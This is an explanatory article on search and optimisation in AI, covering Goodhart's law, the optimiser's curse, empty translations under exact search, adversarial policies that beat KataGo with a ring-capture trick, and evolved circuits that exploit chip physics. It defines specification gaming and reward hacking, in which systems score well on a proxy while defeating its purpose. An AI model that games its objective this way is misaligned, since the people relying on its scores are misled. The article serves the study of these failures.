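# Search and optimisation in AI, and how optimisation pressure produces unintended outcomes

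## Search, objectives and how hard a system optimises

In AI, search and optimisation solve problems by comparing many candidate solutions and keeping those that score best on a numerical measure. A chess program compares moves, while training a neural network involves comparing settings of its weights, the adjustable numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Engineers rely on these methods because they can often write a program that scores a solution, but seldom know how to write down a good solution directly.

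The score is usually a stand-in for what people want, so a strong search can find candidates that score very well but are useless or harmful. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. When the score is a reward or a test result, the usual name is reward hacking.

Hiring a plumber involves all the same parts. Suppose a household with a leaking pipe opens a review site and hires the plumber with the highest average rating. The search space, the set of all candidates the procedure could return, is the list of plumbers on the site, so the household can't choose an unlisted plumber, however good. The objective, the function whose value the procedure tries to make as high (or as low) as possible, is the average rating. The intended goal is what the household wants, a lasting repair at a fair price. The household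 can't observe that before the work is done, so it uses the rating as a proxy, an objective that stands in for something people can't measure directly. This is reasonable because ratings carry information, and the household will probably do better than by picking at random. How much better depends on what errors the ratings contain and how many plumbers the household compares.

### Three families of search

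Some problems can be represented as a tree of choices. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position and the opponent has about as many replies, so after two moves by each side the tree has about 1.5 million branches. No computer can follow all of them to the end of the game. Heuristic search uses a heuristic, a rough estimate of how promising a position is, to decide which branches to explore. Writing a sentence can be represented the same way, with each possible next word as a branch.

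Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and scores each one with a fitness function, the field's name for its objective. It discards the weak candidates and copies the strong ones with small random changes, or mutations. It repeats this process, sometimes for thousands of generations. Because the method needs only a score for each candidate, engineers can apply it to circuits, robot bodies or computer programs, where a small change to the design may not produce a small change in the score.

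Gradient methods also require the objective to change smoothly when the candidate changes a little. Calculus then yields the gradient, which gives how fast the score would change if each adjustable number in the candidate rose. The procedure moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Engineers train almost all large neural networks this way, because a single gradient calculation gives a useful direction for billions of weights at once, whereas random mutation would have to find one by chance.

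### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure selects for high scores. The simplest measure is the number of options compared. A household that picks the best-rated of 100 plumbers applies more pressure than one that picks the best-rated of three. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists a different budget for each way of optimising a language model: computing power for changing the weights, number of samples for selecting among finished answers, and length or number of edits for changing the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. These budgets can't be converted into one another, and a small edit to a prompt can have a large effect. In one production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that an automatic judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary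 that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its job, stayed the same.

Researchers therefore often measure how far optimisation has shifted a system's behaviour. They treat the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, as a probability distribution, and compare the distributions before and after optimisation. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the distribution before optimisation and q is the one after, the divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q. It is zero when the distribution has not changed. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. If a fair coin turns into one that always lands heads, the ratio is 1 divided by ½ on every toss, so the divergence is ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats or exactly one bit.

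The cleanest case is best-of-n: draw n candidates from a model and return the one with the highest score. The score may come from a test, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. For best-of-n the divergence has a simple ceiling:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 candidates this comes to about 1.8 nats, and with 1,000 to about 5.9, so more than sixty times the work adds about four nats. The expression follows from the ranks of the outputs. If no two outputs tie, each has a rank u in the original distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and ordinary draws are spread evenly over these ranks. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n outputs gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

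Earlier papers commonly quoted the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which is a shift of ln 2, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n draws will rarely include the same one twice. Long free-form answers plausibly meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers don't.

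KL divergence measures how far optimisation has moved a policy, which is different from how dangerous the move is. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a faulty score that awards a point to the second. If the policy shifts to produce the first output 70% of the time and the others 15% each, it has moved 0.28 nats but produces the overrated output less often than before. If it instead produces the overrated output 40% of the time, at the expense of the third, it has moved only 0.013 nats but exploits the error more. The danger depends on whether the search moves towards the scoring errors or away from them, and no single figure for pressure can capture that.

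### Goodhart's law

The observation that measures become unreliable under pressure comes from central banking. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable. The Bank used it as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since interest rates alone should then control the money supply. According to Goodhart's *Whither Now?* (1997), broad money (cash plus most bank deposits) then grew far faster than the relation allowed, and within a couple of years it had broken down. He attributes this largely to the banks, which were now free to compete and bid up the interest on large deposits until some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. Similar relations failed in most developed countries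 at about that time. The worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

In its usual wording, Goodhart's law is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Goodhart included the idea in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists that paper as the first reference to the law. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

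Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Noise in a measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. The top-rated plumber on a long list is probably good and has probably also had generous reviewers, because choosing the highest rating selects for both.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike any on which people had checked the measure. Among ordinary people, height correlates with basketball ability. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. The example comes from *New paper* (2018), a summary of the taxonomy by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit.

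In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A company that chooses a site for its past wind speeds and then fills it with windmills may slow the wind enough that the old readings no longer hold. This can happen even if the company understood the wind correctly beforehand.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. For example, lenders use prediction formulas to decide who gets credit, so applicants have reason to make their data look better. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who know such a formula and can alter their data at a cost. If every item costs the same to alter, people make the largest changes to the items the formula weights most heavily. A statistician who foresees this can subtract the expected inflation from the prediction, in which case people keep manipulating their data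 at a cost but gain nothing from it.

Goodhart's own case seems to combine causal and adversarial failure, since the Bank of England changed the rules and commercial banks responded for their own profit. Most search procedures involve no adversary, but noise or an unfamiliar region of the search space can still make a measure fail.

### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts worked out the effect of pure noise before AI researchers took an interest in it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that somebody who estimates the value of several alternatives and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, that is, right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best alternative, which is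 right on average. The winner's true value is at most that of the truly best alternative. So the average winning estimate must be at least as high as the winner's average true value, and in practice it is nearly always higher.

If three alternatives have equal true value and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten alternatives, it is too high by 1.54. Real differences in value reduce this overestimate, because the best alternative is then more likely to have the highest estimate. The reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler's original paper reported. Their 2007 correction fixed a simulation error and raised the average overestimate for three alternatives spaced one unit apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

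In most searches the true values vary as well. Take 100 candidates, each with a true value that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, and let the score add an independent error with the same distribution. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and spread √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 spreads above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the variance, and on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner is therefore really worth about 1.8. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

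| Candidates compared | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The gap between score and true value widens with every row, but the true value rises too. A perfect measure would have found a candidate worth 2.5 among the hundred, so the noise led to a worse choice, but it did not make selection a mistake. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He writes that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring, and that the choice may still be sound. He compares it to the winner's curse among contractors, where the firm that bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated its cost. A result can therefore fall short of its estimate without selection having done any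 harm, at least while errors are normally distributed and independent of value. Errors with heavy tails, where huge mistakes are less rare, can behave differently.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. In the example, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. With the same spread of true values, a score of 4 with an error spread of 2 gives an estimated true value of 0.8, while a score of 3 with an error spread of 1 gives 1.5, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

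These results fit awkwardly with Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relation between proxy and goal. In the table, that relation does not change, since an extra point of score corresponds to an extra half point of value whether the search compares ten candidates or a thousand. Manheim and Garrabrant also claim that any inexact measure must diverge from the goal at the extremes, which is too strong if "inexact" covers every kind of error. Wahi points out that a score that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all candidates correctly, so selecting on it does no damage.

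For the true value to fall, the errors have to sit where hard selection goes. Wahi has a toy model of this with five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The score is nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. A single draw is worth 0.31 on average, and best-of-8 is worth 0.68. Best-of-100 is worth only 0.29, slightly less than no selection, even though the average score has kept rising, from 0.78 to 0.95. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the proxy keeps rising but the intended goal suffers. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to catch this here, because someone who inspected twenty random outputs would have a nine-in-ten chance of never seeing output e, which best-of-n returns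 almost every time once n reaches a thousand.

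## Tree search, and the translation system whose best answer was an empty sentence

A real case of over-optimisation occurred in machine translation in 2019, when two researchers at Cambridge ran an exact search on a system that engineers had only searched approximately. The translations became almost worthless. The ideas behind their search come from route-finding.

### Finding the shortest route

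Suppose a driver wants the shortest route from town S to town G. One route goes through A (20 km, then 50 km) and the other through B (30 km, then 30 km). Greedy search takes the shortest next road and never goes back, so it picks the 70 km route through A over the 60 km route through B.

Best-first search keeps a list of the places it has reached and always continues from the most promising one. The A* algorithm, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, ranks each place by g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. The straight-line distance to G can serve as the estimate, say 35 km from A and 28 km from B. The search then runs as follows:

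1. From S it lists A at 20 + 35 = 55 and B at 30 + 28 = 58.
2. It continues from A, which has the lower total, and reaches G after 70 km. It lists G at 70 but does not stop, because B is still on the list at 58.
3. It continues from B and reaches G after 60 km. G now has the lowest total on the list, so the search stops and returns the route through B.

A* always finds the best route if the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Suppose the search were about to return a route longer than the best one. The first place on the best route that the search had not yet continued from would still be on the list. Its g would be the true distance so far and its h no more than the true remainder, so its total would be at most the length of the best route. The search would therefore have continued from there first. The argument fails if an estimate is too high.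 If the driver believed B was 45 km from G, B would be on the list with a total of 75 km, and the search would stop with the 70 km route.

On a large tree, the list soon becomes too long to work through. Beam search avoids this by keeping only the k best partial routes at each step, where k is the beam width, and permanently discarding the rest. Greedy search is beam search with a width of one. Both take little computation, but they can discard the start of the best route if it looks poor early.

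### An exact search for translations

A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source sentence x and the words so far. One of the options is a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(y_J | y₁, …, y_J₋₁, x)

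Every term is negative, so we can treat its size as the length of a road, and the most probable translation is the shortest route to an end marker. With a typical vocabulary of 32,000 entries, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Engineers therefore used beam search, but nobody knew how often it missed the most probable translation.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search method. It uses depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last fork and tries the next branch. They first run an ordinary beam search and use the score of its translation as a bound. Each extra word adds a negative number to the score, so a partial translation's score can only fall as it grows. Once it falls below the bound, no completion can beat the bound, and the search drops that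 branch. Whenever the search finds a better complete translation, that translation's score becomes the new bound. The method cannot miss the highest-scoring translation, for much the same reason as A*. It assumes that the remaining words will not lower the score, so it never underestimates the score a partial translation could reach.

They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test set. BLEU scores a system's output from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with human reference translations.

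| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained only an end marker. Beam search had produced usable translations only because it failed to find these empty outputs. For sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most probable translation was nearly always empty. A larger and better network reduced the share of empty translations to 25.8%.

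### Why the empty sentence wins

Much of this happens because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and end marker, so longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of only 0.1% at the start, where choosing it would produce an empty sentence. A good translation of 20 words, in which every word and the end marker has a probability of 70%, has a total probability of 0.7²¹, or about 0.06%, which is lower than that of the empty sentence.

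Greedy search never finds the empty translation, because it chooses a first word with a probability of 70% over an end marker with a probability of 0.1%. A beam of width 10 also misses it if ten possible first words are more probable than 0.1%. A wider beam may keep it, and its score then stays fixed while the score of every unfinished translation falls with each added word.

To prevent empty translations, Stahlberg and Byrne first required each output to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence. The best-scoring outputs then clustered just above the minimum, which suggests a general bias towards short outputs rather than a problem specific to empty ones. They next fixed the exact length of each translation. This search was slower and finished in reasonable time for only 48.3% of sentences. On those sentences, beam search scored 37.0. Exact search also scored 37.0 when restricted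 to the length beam search had chosen, and 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human reference.

Engineers don't know the reference length beforehand, so they often use length normalisation, which divides the score by the number of words. On the same subset this raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

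Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked what beam search was rewarding by accident. They define a word's surprisal as the negative logarithm of its probability. At each step, they add to the score a penalty equal to the squared difference between the surprisal of the chosen word and that of the most probable one. They prove that exact search with a large enough penalty returns the same result as greedy search, and that a version for sets of k candidates reproduces beam search. In the example above, ending the sentence at once has a surprisal of 6.9, against 0.36 for the best first word, so the empty translation incurs a penalty of about 43 while the good one has no penalty.

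They connect this with a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. On 1,000 English–French sentences, the BLEU score of ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500, but it stayed above 36 with the best of their penalties. The evidence for the penalties is stronger than for the hypothesis, since the two penalties that measured evenness most directly worked worst. The penalties may help mainly by discouraging very improbable steps.

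Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable output is a poor target. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from several models. On German–English news, these covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average, so the models had spread their probability over a huge number of different translations. Some sentences had empty translations among their samples, but only about once in 1,000 draws. A model can therefore represent how people translate reasonably well even when its most probable output is absurd, because thousands of good translations share the remaining probability.

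Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 translations, measures how similar each one is to the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An empty sentence resembles none of the others, so it is not chosen. The method beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, but did worse on German–English news. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because Eikema and Aziz judged the results with the same similarity measure that the method maximises. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also argues that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but examines what causes the bad modes (the most probable outputs) and whether searching for them can still be useful.

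In all these accounts, probability was a usable proxy for translation quality among the outputs that a weak search returned. It failed for the most probable outputs, which only a strong search could find.

### Chess, Go and the attacks on KataGo

In chess and Go the rules decide who has won, so a search that reaches the end of the game can measure the true objective directly. Programs usually have to stop earlier, so they estimate the value of the positions at the limit of the search and pass these values back up the tree, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Deeper search normally improves play. *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies that found a strong correlation between the two, and faster hardware, which allowed deeper search, was a key reason for the success of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

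Deeper search does not always improve decisions, even in games with clear rules. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) describes a large class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions increasingly random, unless it reaches the end of the game. A better evaluation function removed the problem in one such game. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and estimates of those values fall into only a few distinct levels. Parts of chess can meet these conditions, but the effect is not widespread in real games.

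A learned estimate can also have blind spots that never show up in ordinary play. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which extends a tree one position at a time, mostly along promising branches. The number of extensions, called visits, measures how much it searches.

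In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule against such passes stopped it completely. The next one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

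More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but slowly. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, though each of these two tests had only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

KataGo's developers then began some of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. One defence used nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and the other used a different type of network, a vision transformer.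 The table gives the results against newly adapted attackers, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
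| Same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Newly adapted attackers could still win games against every version of KataGo, each time with a variant of the ring of stones. Because the attackers differ from row to row, the figures don't show whether KataGo became safer or weaker over time. Tseng and colleagues also found that training on attacks protected a network well against those attacks but not against the new variants, even though the variants look much alike to a human player.

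The weakness in these games was the network's estimate of who was winning, which the attacker had optimised its play to exploit. The objective was sound, since capturing KataGo's stones does win the game. More search gave KataGo better moves because looking ahead can correct a bad estimate, but in translation, searching further down the tree could not reveal that an empty sentence was useless.

### Reasoning guided by step-level verifiers

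Language models that solve problems in written steps can also use tree search. Each branch is a possible next step, and the search chooses which branches to keep using scores from a verifier, a model that scores full or partial answers. One kind of verifier, a process reward model, estimates whether each step is correct. Step-level search can therefore drop a bad line of reasoning early, which best-of-n can't do because it scores only finished answers.

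Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this kind of search with repeated sampling, in which a model writes many independent solutions. They used two models with 7 billion parameters and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among those returned. On grade-school problems, search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method returned one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

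To find the cause, they examined failed searches that used another verifier, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the model had produced steps that could have led to the answer, but the verifier had ranked them too low for the search to keep them. Coverage does favour repeated sampling, since it counts a correct solution even if nobody could pick it out from the other 31.

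Noise in the scores can produce such mistakes. Suppose the right step's true value is two units higher than that of any wrong step, and every score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A single wrong step outscores the right one 8% of the time. With 15 wrong steps, at least one does so 41% of the time, and with 63, 62% of the time. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a maximum useful beam width from this effect. This width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the advantage of correct paths and σ is the noise. With the language model's own probabilities as the score, the best width was one, so search gave no benefit. Scoring the same language model's steps with a process reward model allowed much wider beams.

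Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a single choice among m viable steps and d dead ends. If a viable step leads by at most γ standard deviations of noise, the chance that a dead end wins is at least

Φ(a)ᵐ × [1 − Φ(a + γ)ᵈ]

for any cutoff a, where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The first factor is the chance that every viable step scores below the cutoff, and the second is the chance that at least one dead end scores above it. For one viable step, 15 dead ends and a lead of two, the best cutoff gives 20%, about half the true figure of 41%. Mistakes also accumulate, because the search cannot recover a step it has dropped. With an 8% risk at each of eight steps, a greedy search stays on a viable path only 51% of the time.

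Independent noise in the verifier's scores probably explains only part of why wider searches give worse results. As with the optimiser's curse, independent, normally distributed errors should not make results worse if the wider search adds right and wrong steps in constant proportion. But a verifier that scores one dubious argument too highly will probably do the same for every variation of it, and a search that keeps only the top-scoring candidates may then keep mostly those variations.

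Joo and Klabjan's search accounts for these shared errors. It chooses a set of steps by adding up their scores and subtracting a penalty that is larger when the steps are similar. The penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain if similar steps have similar errors. If B is the largest error on one step, the penalty is 2B for two identical steps but only about 1.4B for two unrelated ones. The search therefore keeps some lower-scoring alternatives.

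They report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary step-level search, with almost no extra running time. The changes in their results table range from −0.2 to +7.8 percentage points, and simple averages of the relative changes fall between 3% and 28%. The largest relative gains come from a competition set of only 30 problems, on which one model rose from 4.4% to 8.9%. On a set of 500 problems, the same model improved from 66.4% to 70.2% with a bigger search budget. The method seems to help, but in most cases by only a few percentage points.

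Some searches draw steps at random in proportion to their scores instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show that small verifier errors can still add up. In a version of their example, the letters a and b should appear equally often, but the verifier overrates a by 10%, so the search picks it 52.4% of the time. The bias would be unnoticeable over ten letters, but over 10,000 the search produces about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, and chance alone would seldom shift the count by more than 100. Their algorithm sometimes erases its latest step and tries again, and they prove that this stops the damage from growing with length for a broad class of verifier errors.

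Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, instead let the language model propose steps one at a time and accept each with a probability that depends on its scores. They repeat the process independently and take a majority vote on the final answers, so a step with a mistakenly high score can mislead some attempts without misleading them all. Across five sets of reasoning problems, this gave higher average accuracy than the beam searches and voting methods they compared it with.

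## Evolutionary search, and solutions that exploited their test conditions

Tree search builds a solution step by step, so it needs a way to judge unfinished solutions. Unfinished electronic circuits are difficult to judge because half a circuit usually does nothing. Evolutionary search avoids this problem by testing only complete candidates. Some of the designs it produces are better than researchers thought possible, while others score well only because of a quirk in the test.

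### How a genetic algorithm works

The best-known form of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and wants the most useful set of items from this list:

| Item | Weight | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 3 kg | 8 |
| Stove | 2 kg | 5 |
| Camera | 2 kg | 3 |
| Sleeping bag | 2 kg | 7 |
| Book | 1 kg | 1 |
| Food | 3 kg | 9 |

The algorithm needs an encoding, a way to write every candidate as a string. Six bits are enough here, one per item in the order of the table, with 1 for an item the hiker packs and 0 for one that stays at home. The string 110010 stands for the tent, stove and book. The fitness function adds up the usefulness of the packed items and gives zero to any load over 10 kg. One generation then runs as follows:

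1. The algorithm creates a population of random strings, say 110010 (fitness 14), 001101 (19), 011010 (9) and 111101, which weighs 12 kg and so scores 0.
2. Selection picks parents, with better chances for fitter strings. If the chances are proportional to fitness, each draw picks 001101 with a probability of 19/42, or 45%, and never picks 111101.
3. Crossover cuts two parents at the same random point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. Cutting 110010 and 001101 after the fourth bit gives 110001 (22) and 001110 (11). A second pair, 011010 and 001101, cut after the second bit, gives 011101 (24).
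4. Mutation flips each bit with a small probability. Here it flips only the first bit of 001110, which adds the tent and raises the fitness from 11 to 19.

Many versions also copy the best old string unchanged into the new generation, which here keeps 001101. The four strings now score 19, 22, 19 and 24, so the average has doubled from 10.5 to 21. The best possible load leaves out only the camera and the book and scores 29.

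The hiker has no gradient to follow, because each item is either packed or left behind. A genetic algorithm needs neither a gradient nor an equation that links a design to its score, so engineers can build each candidate, run it and measure what happens. Following a gradient usually takes much less computation where one is available, but there are exceptions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites several teams whose evolutionary algorithms competed well with standard reinforcement learning on Atari video games.

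The main drawback of evolutionary search is the number of tests it needs, since each test yields a single number and doesn't show which bits to change. The score also has to reward small improvements, or the algorithm does little better than random guessing. Selection can favour traits that nobody put in the fitness function. When researchers first evolved computer programs, the programs filled up with code that did nothing. Random changes to useless code do no harm, so a program with a lot of it was more likely to have working offspring. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs grew until testing them made the search extremely slow. Some newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, have a language model write the changes instead of making them at random.

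### Thompson's tone detector

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit directly on a chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment in detail. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing bits to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. Each cell had 18 configuration bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described the whole circuit, and the number of possible strings has 542 digits.

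The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. The chip's cells react within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

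To score a circuit, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, giving a reading i. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness was

| k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones, whichever was higher. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference mattered. When they were equal, small measurement effects gave some credit to circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the population could not get past them. Thompson adjusted the constants until such a copy scored zero. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, and he stresses that the score must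 allow very small improvements to count.

The population had 50 strings. The best string in each generation survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. The probability of crossover was 70%, and each new string had 2.7 mutations on average. The 5,000 generations required 250,000 tests of five seconds each, which took about two weeks.

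In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100.

Thompson then examined which parts of the final circuit mattered. He traced every path that could lead to the output and found that these paths included only about half of the cells and wires. He also fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells. Some cells with no path to the output also mattered, and fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance.

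An engineer normally treats such cells as logic gates that are either on or off, and follows design rules that make this a good approximation. But each cell is a group of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously and can affect nearby parts. The genetic algorithm followed no design rules and kept any arrangement that scored well. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property, perhaps parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended storage of small electric charges between neighbouring parts of a chip. The unconnected cells lie next to the paths of critical signals, so they may work by slightly changing how long those signals are delayed.

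Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that had occurred during the experiment. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. When he opened the windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone flickered in the same way. These faults are milder than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they write that the circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the lab.

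He also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new location, performance was perfect again. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a stronger dependence on the individual chip in a similar experiment on modern chips. They first loaded one hand-made oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. The evolved oscillator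 was unsteady even on its original chip, which may partly explain why it transferred less well than Thompson's circuit.

To fix this, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly. He warned that this was not certain to work, because no test could include every combination of conditions.

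### Falling creatures, a radio and an empty list

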